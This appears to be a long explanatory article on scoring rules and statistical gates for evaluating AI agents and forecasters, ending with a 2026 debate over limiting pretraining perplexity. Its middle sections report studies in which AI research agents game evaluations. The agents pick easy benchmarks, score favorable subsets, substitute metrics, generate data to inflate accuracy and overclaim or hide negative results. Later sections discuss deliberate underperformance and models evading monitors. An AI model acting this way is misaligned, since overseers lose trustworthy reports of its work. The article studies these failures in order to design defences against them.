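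Dominus also found that subtracting the market's full Brier score overcorrects for question difficulty. When the market's score rises by 0.1 from one question to another, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, so an average forecaster who picked questions that were hard for the market would look better than one who picked easy ones. The difference between the questions with the most and least certain prices was 0.035, twice the 0.017 by which the superforecasters beat the market. The superforecasters' own mix of questions gave them no such advantage, since correcting for it changed their score by less than 0.001.

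A gate with a fixed pass mark would also be affected by changes in question difficulty. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted the average score into a *Brier Index*, (1 − √average score) × 100, where higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then corrected this because it is equivalent to absolute error for a single question. The distortion is already small with ten independent questions. But the index moves with the average difficulty of the question pool. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their margin over the market hadn't changed. A gate with a pass mark of 78 would have accepted them in April and rejected them in August.

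### Risk at every level of coverage

Some systems give an answer and a confidence level, and decline to answer when their confidence is too low. Researchers call this *selective classification*, and they call the share of cases answered the *coverage*. The usual error measure, *selective risk*, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of answers. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing by the number of cases instead, which they call *generalized risk*:

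| Model | Answers, of 100 cases | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| Bold | 80 | 8 | 10% | 8% |

Neither figure shows which model is better, because the cautious model might have done just as well or much worse on the other 60 cases. A model that never answers has a generalized risk of zero. The solution is to collect an answer and a confidence level for every case, then compute the risk at every possible cutoff. This produces a *risk-coverage curve*, so the agent no longer chooses the coverage.

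Evaluators often summarize the curve by the area under it. Traub and colleagues show that with selective risk, this area gives too much weight to confident errors. With 100 cases, an error on the model's most confident answer counts about seven times as much as an error on its fiftieth most confident, compared with about twice as much under generalized risk. Switching to generalized risk substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of six data sets. Both areas depend only on the order of the confidence levels, so, like AUC, they don't detect inflated probabilities.

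If only the agent's chosen answers are available, the evaluator should at least report coverage, the share of questions the agent attempted. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that even a proper score is strictly comparable between models only at the same coverage, since a model that answers only when confident will look better for that reason alone. Among eight models on SimpleQA, the share of questions left unanswered ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%.

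### AI scientists that choose their own benchmarks

AI research agents often choose the data they evaluate their own methods on. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, would choose easy data. They invented a task that the systems couldn't have seen in training, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes. They built 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, gave them random names, shuffled the list and asked each system to pick four.

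In one condition, the systems saw the best previous accuracy on each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones. In the other, they saw no scores. Luo and colleagues ran each system 1,000 times in each condition, although many runs of The AI Scientist v2 named no benchmark. The table shows how its choices divided among the five levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Previous scores shown | Previous scores hidden |
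|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

The system's choices were close to even without scores, but it strongly favored easy benchmarks when scores were shown. Favoring easy benchmarks would raise the accuracy it could report, but not necessarily its improvement on previous work, because the earlier results were also better on them. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard benchmarks. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice with scores shown, it took the first four on the list.

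Luo and colleagues also looked for selective use of metrics. They defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy and corrupted some test labels so that one version would look worse. They found no evidence that either system deliberately reported only the flattering version, but the systems' choices were often arbitrary. When one of the metrics came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whether or not it looked better. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs, often substituting its own.

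The clearest distortions came from changes to the data. In a third test, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate method could reach only about 80% or 70% accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% to 100% accuracy in four of 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or generated new data, and its papers didn't always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and didn't disclose it in either case.

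A reader of the finished paper would struggle to notice such choices. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of fault, including biased benchmark selection, in projects half of which contained the fault. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it still flagged 30% of the sound projects as faulty.

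### A sealed test set

A stronger protection is to let someone else run the final test on data that the agent never sees. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, adopted this approach after a pilot study for Agent4Sci, a testbed in which AI agents try to improve published scientific models. In the pilot, an agent received the original paper, code and data for 12 tasks and reported its own results. It severely gamed the evaluation on five of them. The gaming included scoring only a favorable subset of the test data, using test data to choose a model, changing the metric and writing final outputs directly into the code. Zhong and colleagues caution that such gaming need not be malicious, since research code often lacks fixed data splits or clearly defined metrics.

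In the final version, one agent improves the model using only training and validation data, a second runs the submitted model on the hidden test set, and a third audits the full record for misconduct. Zhong and colleagues tested four agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 25 tasks, and the auditors flagged no run. That clean result is more convincing because the auditors had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot. At least one agent also beat the best published result on each of the 20 benchmarks.

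The hidden test set doesn't explain all of the improvement. The researchers also repaired the code, fixed the data splits and checked that they could reproduce the published results, which left the agents fewer ambiguities to exploit. The final version also used a different set of tasks. But hiding the test data does make one kind of gaming impossible, because an agent can't choose a favorable subset to score itself on if it never computes its own test score.

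Agents can still choose what to report when a task has no external test. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs by eight combinations of models and software on 100 research tasks, most of them open-ended. An AI judge, which agreed well with human experts, found that agents overclaimed and concealed negative results in 78.1% of the runs and used a poorly matched or substituted metric in 68.1%. These rates are much worse than the metric results of Luo and colleagues would suggest, but the judge applied a broader definition and didn't require evidence of intent. Fei and colleagues argue that adding a score would only create a new target, and that the remedy is to check whether the method supports the conclusion, using a check the agent can't control.

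One of their cases shows why hidden test data may not be enough. An agent had to learn an equation's solution from training examples, but the task's documentation stated the exact solution. The agent submitted that formula without reading the training data, and its error on the held-out inputs was close to zero. The judge, which could read the code, marked the run as invalid.

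## Repeated attempts on the same test set

A hidden test set stops an agent from choosing its own cases, but not from making repeated attempts. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this problem, because propriety concerns expected scores, while a gate uses the score on a finite sample. A worse candidate can beat a better one on that sample by luck, and the more candidates an agent submits, the more likely it is that at least one will.

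Suppose the company tests new versions of its model on a fixed set of tasks and keeps any version that scores higher than the current one. One new version is really 2 percentage points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. This version has about a 16% chance of scoring higher, and when it does, the company records an average gain of about 1 point instead of the real loss of 2. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same kind of case to show how a rule that accepts any measured gain overstates progress.

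### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a program in which an AI agent improves the training code of a small language model. The agent edits one file, trains the model for five minutes and measures bits per byte, an average log score, on validation text. It keeps the edit if the number falls and discards it otherwise. The agent can run about 100 experiments a night. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a two-day run in which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements.

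The log score is strictly proper, but it does not correct for the number of attempts. An agent that only retrained the same model with a new random seed each time would still beat its previous best about six times on average over 700 runs. The real agent gained at least one improvement this way. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure pointed out that the last improvement in the project's chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137.

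*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on rewarding contributors to open research challenges, measured this noise with a version of autoresearch for Apple computers. Scores from repeated runs of the same code had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, so the best of 100 runs would be about 0.095 below the average by luck alone. Halving the batch size, a real improvement, lowered the score by only slightly more, about three standard deviations. These figures come from 26 runs on one small machine, and the noise may differ on the faster hardware Karpathy used.

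Much of the progress in Karpathy's run was real, since applying the 20 changes to a larger model cut its training time by 11%. But that test applied all 20 changes together, so some may have contributed nothing.

### Three sources of false promotion

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* attributes false promotions to picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and adapting later candidates to earlier results.

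Picking the top scorer among several candidates favors those whose scores are high by chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of the Chatbot Arena rankings, found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best measured score will be about two standard errors too high on average.

Repeated testing increases the chance of passing by luck, as does picking the best of several candidates. Both problems occur even if every round uses fresh test cases, and a gate can correct for both by making each test stricter.

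Adaptation is a problem only when the gate reuses its test cases. Suppose an agent finds 25 useless tweaks that each look one standard error better on the test set. If their effects are independent and add up, the combined version looks five standard errors better, because the total gain grows 25-fold while the noise grows only 5-fold. The combined version is no better than the original on new cases, but a useless candidate chosen without looking at the test set would score this well less than once in a million times.

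### How REUSE limits false promotions

One defense is to tell the agent less. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, and rounds the score it releases. REUSE, the gate proposed in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust*, reveals only its decision. For tasks with pass-or-fail results, it works as follows:

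1. The gate runs the candidate and the current version on the same tasks. It counts the wins, where only the candidate succeeds, and the losses, where only the current version succeeds.
2. It applies a *sign test*. If the candidate is no better, each task on which the versions differ is at best a fair coin toss for the candidate. The test calculates how likely fair coin tosses are to produce at least this many wins.
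3. If this probability is below a strict limit, the candidate passes. When several candidates pass, the gate promotes the one with the largest measured gain.
4. The agent learns which candidate the gate promoted, if any, but no scores or results for individual tasks.

The strict limit comes from an error budget, such as a 5% chance that the gate makes even one false promotion in the whole run. The agent can adapt to past decisions, but those decisions are its only information about the test set, so after any given history of decisions it would submit the same candidates whatever the test cases were. REUSE can therefore treat every possible history as a set of tests planned in advance and divide the budget among them.

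With K candidates per round, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories with p promotions before round t, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the promotion rounds. With a total budget of 0.05, each candidate in round t gets

0.05 × 1/(t(t + 1)) × 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) ÷ (C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹).

The second and third factors each add up to 1 over all values of t and p, so the total never exceeds 0.05. In the first round with 8 candidates, each one gets 0.05 × ½ × ½ ÷ 8, or about 0.0016. Half of this goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. If the two versions differ on 40 tasks, the candidate needs at least 31 wins to pass, compared with 26 for an ordinary 5% test.

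### The price of repeated testing

The budget for each candidate shrinks as tests and promotions accumulate, so later improvements must be larger for the gate to detect them. If d is the share of tasks on which the two versions differ, n is the number of tasks and δ is the candidate's budget, the smallest gain that the gate can reliably detect is about

√(2d × ln(2/δ)/n).

Here are some values for 8 candidates per round and versions that differ on 10% of tasks:

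| Round | Earlier promotions | Budget per candidate | Detectable gain with 2,000 tasks | Detectable gain with 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.0 points | 2.7 points |

By round 100, the company needs about five times as many tasks as in round 1 to detect the same gain. If the agent finds the large improvements first, the later gains will be smaller and take even more tasks to detect.

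For a broad class of gates, the paper proves that the threshold must rise with the number of promotions as well as the number of rounds. In the proof, an agent that sees only the gate's decisions proposes a series of small but real improvements and attaches a useless tweak to each. It sets the size of each improvement so that the gate accepts the candidate only if the tweak happens to look good on the test set. Every acceptance therefore identifies a lucky tweak. Finally, the agent submits a candidate that applies all the lucky tweaks again but makes no real improvement.

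The luck in this last candidate's score, measured in standard errors, grows with √p, where p is the number of acceptances. Under the theorem's conditions, a threshold set at any fixed multiple of √p is eventually too low, and the probability of a false promotion tends to one. REUSE's threshold rises slightly faster than √p. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't show that every gate for pass-or-fail tasks needs a threshold that rises faster than √p.

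### REUSE in practice

The paper tested REUSE in a loop where Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, adjusted a program that predicts forest types. Each run had 200 rounds with up to 8 candidates per round. The gates judged candidates on 2,000 reused cases, and the researchers checked every promotion on 50,000 others. These are the totals for 30 runs and the average final improvement:

| Gate | Promotions | False promotions | Final improvement |
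|---|---|---|---|
| Largest measured gain | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 points |
| Largest measured gain, editing one of the top four versions | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 points |
| 5% divided equally among 1,600 tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

The simplest gate's final version was as good as REUSE's, so its 75 false promotions had little effect on the outcome. REUSE's advantage is that the company can trust each accepted change, which matters if every accepted version goes into use. A larger test set was only a partial substitute for REUSE. Using 10,000 cases reduced the simplest gate's overstatement of its final improvement from 0.43 points to 0.15, but the gate still made 71 false promotions.

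The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error budget, because REUSE also screened candidates on 20,000 development cases. In a follow-up with ten runs, REUSE queried the reused test set only about four times per run. A variant that queried the test set in every round also made no false promotions, but it accepted only 30 changes in 30 runs.

Another experiment made the screening much weaker to isolate the effect of the sign test. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the current version and made no false promotions among 47. Without the sign test, the same procedure made six false promotions.

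### SAGE and TRUST

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate for agents that edit their own written instructions. Like REUSE, the gate compares wins and losses on the same tasks, but it can count each loss more heavily than a win. It also limits the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break. REUSE has no such limit, so it could promote a version with 60 wins and 20 losses even if the 20 lost tasks were important.

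The researchers compared SAGE with a gate that accepts any edit that raises the average score, using four language models and five benchmarks. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a set of math problems, accepted edits broke 36.5% of previously solved problems under the average-score gate and none under SAGE.

SAGE's acceptance rule tests every edit at the same significance level and doesn't divide an error budget among possible histories. False promotions can therefore accumulate over a long run, and reusing the same cases could make this worse.

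*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a gate called TRUST, which allows some mistakes but limits the proportion of accepted updates that are bad. TRUST measures evidence with e-values. With the settings in the main experiment, the first update needs an e-value of at least 100. After one acceptance, using the same amount of the error budget gives a threshold of 50, because one mistake among many acceptances is a smaller proportion. REUSE, by contrast, becomes stricter after each promotion because it is designed to prevent even one mistake. A language model can adjust how much of TRUST's error budget each update gets.

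Gao and colleagues ran 30 rounds of self-improvement with two language models on three benchmarks, using 200 validation examples for each benchmark:

| Gate | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any measured gain | 45.59% | 23.6 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 points |

Two stricter gates were designed to prevent even one false acceptance. One accepted nothing, and the other accepted three updates in all its runs combined. With so few validation examples, gates this strict almost stopped progress.

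TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Under it, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates make performance worse by 10 points or more. The guarantee also relies on the assumption that reusing cases inflates a bad candidate's measured advantage by no more than a set amount, which was 2 points in the main experiment. Gao and colleagues don't provide a way to find the right amount from data. REUSE avoids this assumption by restricting feedback.

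### How much harm reuse does

Reusing a test set is often less harmful than the worst case suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude-based research agents eight machine learning tasks. Agents that were told only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. A company may therefore lose little by withholding full scores.

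In another test, a fresh agent received a description of the winning method in at most 32 tokens and no access to the validation data. It largely reproduced the original performance, so most of the gain didn't depend on details of particular validation cases. But when the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

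Repeated attempts inflate scores more when the test set is small. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, while Hu and Tang studied much smaller ones. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher. The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 reused items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

The stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested did not beat this simple rule over whole runs. One possible reason is that a version that scores well by luck raises the score that later versions must beat, which would block some bad changes but could also block good ones.

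Testing on new cases keeps an agent from raising its score by adapting to old ones. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service model that must match the deployed version on a simulated test, then pass a comparison on live traffic and get human approval before release. The code company could similarly compare versions on changes written after the agent submitted its candidate.

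A fresh test set still needs enough items to give a precise estimate. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points.

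## When the agent can change the outcome or wants a low score

Even if the company tests every candidate on new cases, a proper score rewards honesty only if the agent's report does not affect the outcome and the agent wants to score well. The first condition fails when a model's forecasts influence engineers, and the second fails when a developer faces restrictions if its model looks too capable.

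### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose engineers put more work into a code change when the model says it is likely to succeed. Each increase of 0.1 in the report raises the true probability of success by 0.04, and a report of 0.6 makes the true probability exactly 0.6:

| Report | True probability after the report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.234 |
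| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.240 |

Only the report of 0.6 is accurate, but 0.8 has the best expected score. Normally the agent can't affect the p(1 − p) part of its expected Brier score. Here a higher report makes success more likely and the outcome more predictable, which lowers that part by more than a modest exaggeration adds to the rest of the score. If each increase of 0.1 raised the true probability by 0.06 instead, the model's best report would be 1, although the change would then work only 84% of the time.

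A report that matches the probability it brings about is called a *fixed point*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use fixed points as their standard of honesty. They prove that no strictly proper score always gives a fixed point the best expected score. For any such score and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some way for the report to influence the outcome that makes this probability the only fixed point but gives another report a better expected score.

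The reason is visible in the curve H, the expected score of an honest agent. If f(r) is the probability that report r brings about, the agent's expected score is

H(r) + (f(r) − r)H′(r),

and its slope is f′(r)H′(r) + (f(r) − r)H″(r). At a fixed point the second part is zero, which leaves f′(r)H′(r). Unless the report has no influence there or the curve is flat, a small misreport in one direction improves the expected score. The Brier curve is flat only at 0.5, and even there a strong enough influence makes a report of 0 or 1 better.

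Setting the slope to zero also gives the size of the error:

r − f(r) = f′(r) × H′(r)/H″(r).

For the Brier score, the error is the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 0.5. In the example, it is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, the gap between 0.8 and 0.68. In simulations with the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors above 5 to 10%.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a company that knows a limit on the model's influence over the outcome can make the error as small as it likes by choosing an exponential curve. With H(r) = −e^(10r), for example, the model in the table would report about 0.67 when the true probability is 0.63. But this score gives an accept-or-reject threshold of 0.9 about 3,000 times as much weight as a threshold of 0.1, so it barely penalizes errors among low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no score can make the error arbitrarily small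 when there are three or more outcomes.

Honesty may not be enough either. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw money if the forecast alarms them. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The Brier score treats 0.1 and 0.9 as equally good, although a forecast of 0.1 leaves the bank fairly safe and a forecast of 0.9 probably ruins it. The forecast with the best expected score is 1, which raises the chance of a run to about 95%.

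The company could instead train the model without rewarding it for influencing outcomes. It would collect outcomes, fit the model to them as if its reports didn't affect them, and repeat. In the code example, a first report of 0.9 leads to a success rate of 0.72, which becomes the next report. The following reports are 0.65 and 0.62, and they continue toward 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this procedure and several others, including prediction markets, lead to fixed points or close to them. These procedures don't ensure that the fixed point is desirable.

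Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested another remedy in 2017, hiding a random share of the reports from everyone and scoring only those. A hidden report can't influence its outcome, so the ordinary guarantee applies again. The model then forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast. That is useful for predicting a bank run, but a forecast about code would leave out how engineers respond to it.

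### When only approved actions reveal outcomes

A gate also lets a model influence its score, because the gate's decision determines which outcomes the company observes. Suppose the company merges changes rated 0.8 or higher and never runs the rest. A model that gives a change a 0.85 chance of working has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1275 if it reports 0.85. If it reports 0.79, the company rejects the change and has no outcome to score. The model can thus avoid being scored on hard cases, much as a forecaster can by skipping questions.

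The problem can be worse when the model's reports determine which action the company takes. Suppose a bug has two possible fixes, A with a 0.6 chance of working and B with a 0.05 chance. The company applies the fix with the higher report and scores only that report. If the model reports honestly, the company applies A and the expected Brier score is 0.24. If the model reports 0 for A and 0.05 for B, the company applies B and the expected score is 0.0475, which is lower and therefore better. The model improves its score by steering the company to a fix that will almost certainly fail, because that failure is easy to predict. Nobody finds out that the report on A was false, because A is never tried.

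In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no score that treats success and failure symmetrically gives an expert good incentives under this decision rule, which rules out the Brier and log scores. A suitable asymmetric score can remove the reason to steer the decision. If the company adds a penalty of 1 for failure to the Brier score, an honest report on a fix with probability p has an expected score of 1 − p². This is 0.64 for A and almost 1 for B, so the model also prefers A. But it can still report any probability below 0.6 for B without consequence.

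Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues later showed that a strict incentive for honesty about every action requires every action to have some chance of being taken. The company then divides each score by the probability of the action it took. If it takes an action with probability π, the expected contribution to the score is

π × (expected score)/π = expected score.

The decision probability cancels, so the model can't improve its score by changing the decision. In the gate example, the company could run a random 5% of the rejected changes and count each of their scores 20 times. If a change had a 0.85 chance of working, reporting 0.79 would then have an expected penalty of 0.1311, slightly worse than the 0.1275 expected from reporting 0.85.

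Randomizing lowers the company's overall chance of fixing the bug, from 60% to about 57% if it applies the lower-rated fix 5% of the time. Randomizing less often reduces this loss but adds noise, since a Brier score of 0.9 on an action taken 5% of the time is divided by 0.05 and counts as 18. A software company may be able to run rejected changes in a sandbox, where failures do little harm, but a drug regulator can't approve rejected drugs at random. Randomizing also doesn't help if approval itself is part of the model's objective, because the model still has an incentive to exaggerate.

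Rubi Hudson, who also worked on the 2023 paper, proposed a way to keep a deterministic decision. Two forecasters each report a probability for every action, and each one's score is its own Brier score minus its rival's. If both know the true probability p of the action taken, the first forecaster's expected score is

(p − r₁)² − (p − r₂)².

The term p(1 − p) has canceled, so neither forecaster gains from a more predictable action. They also cannot settle on the same lie if each acts in its own interest. If both report 0 for fix A, either one can report 0.6 instead, get the company to apply A, and beat its rival by 0.36 on average.

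The cancellation depends on the forecasters having the same information. If one understands fix B much better than its rival, it gains by steering the company toward B, where its advantage is larger. Two copies of one model would have the same information, but they might find it easier to collude.

### Agents that want a bad score

A strictly proper score deters lying only if the agent wants a good score. For a yes-or-no outcome, the expected score gets worse as the report moves away from the agent's belief in either direction, so an agent that wants the worst expected score should always report 0 or 1. For example, an agent that believes 0.7 worsens its expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.70 by reporting 0 instead of 0.7.

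Such extreme errors are easy to notice, and someone who reversed the reports would recover much of the agent's information. An agent that wanted to look ignorant could instead report the base rate every time. Any scoring rule would give it the same score as a truly ignorant agent that did this, because the reports and outcomes are the same in both cases.

A good score is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a bad score is of inability. An agent that consistently predicts outcomes it couldn't have seen or influenced must have relevant information, but one that predicts badly may either lack the information or not be using it. This makes proper scores safer for gates that require an ability than for gates that require its absence.

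### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a gate of the second kind for AI development in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. He argued that perplexity should inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone. The proposal concerns models straight after pretraining. The published figures are log-perplexities, or average log scores, so a lower number means a stronger model.

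overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model in November was already at 0.732.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, estimates that the decline in OpenAI's loss sped up in early 2026, from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year. At the later rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

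Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own losses and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, lists the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

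| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

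Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in their public one, so small differences between the two companies mean little.

There is a good case for tracking loss, which summarizes broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. It can also give warning of untested abilities before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan considers it much more informative than training compute. California's and New York's frontier AI laws use a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but most Claude models released in 2026 were below it, including some of the most capable.

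### Two private scales

OpenAI measured its models on its own code. Anthropic used different data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A loss of 0.237 at Anthropic doesn't mean its model predicts text better than an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.761. The developers can't yet adopt a shared numerical limit, and outsiders can't check either company's figures without access to its data.

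In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more worried about comparing models, because scores also depend on how a model splits text into tokens and what data it was trained on. Measuring bits per byte would address differences in tokenization but not in training data.

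In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Results on the three collections were strongly correlated, so the kind of text may matter less than critics of OpenAI's code-based measure feared.

### Progress after pretraining

A limit on pretraining loss doesn't cover what a model learns afterward. The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the capability score rose by 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan used this pair to illustrate his first objection. Pachocki had also named progress outside pretraining as a weakness of the measure.

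To estimate how much progress would continue under a limit, Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the best open-weight models' annual gain of 13.3 points (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this pattern holds elsewhere, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold for the leading closed models, especially if a limit made developers concentrate on later stages of training.

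Halving the speed could still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as part of a broader agreement, although they think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to be trained further into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably help build smarter AIs despite the limit.

### The cost of looking weaker

Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to report a higher loss. The log score can't prevent this, because a very capable model can get a terrible loss by assigning zero probability to a single thing that occurs.

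Kaplan argues that a developer would lose almost nothing by looking weaker on this measure. Customers use the finished model and don't pay for its pretraining loss, and reasonable training choices could raise the loss without making the final product worse. To look weaker on a broad test of the finished model, a developer would have to release a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors could detect more easily.

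Larsen and colleagues agree that a developer could game perplexity, and they warn that it may be unclear what counts as gaming if a developer changes its training objective. They recommend that auditors inspect the training methods and data, and train the model further to bring out any hidden ability. If an auditor can bring the loss below the limit with a little training, the developer's higher figure doesn't establish that the model is weak. The model may still have the ability even if the auditor fails. Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice the worst gaming and improve the standard over time.

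### Whether a limit would make models safer

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a flaw in even one environment's rewards can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

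According to 机器之心, Kaplan also compared four models that had the same later training. In an automated audit, misaligned behavior fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from a score of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He called this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the audit.

There is a safety argument on the other side. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. Kaplan accepts this but replies that monitor models can improve too. Neither company's data shows which risk is larger.

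Developers would keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in place, and Larsen and colleagues warn that they could catch up quickly once it was relaxed or broken. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still expect the delay to be worth having, but would prefer an agreement that also slowed the search for better methods.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees', and these evaluators could test unreleased models directly. Kaplan also suggests that developers wait after training a new frontier model before using it for AI capabilities research, so that the evaluators have time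 to finish.
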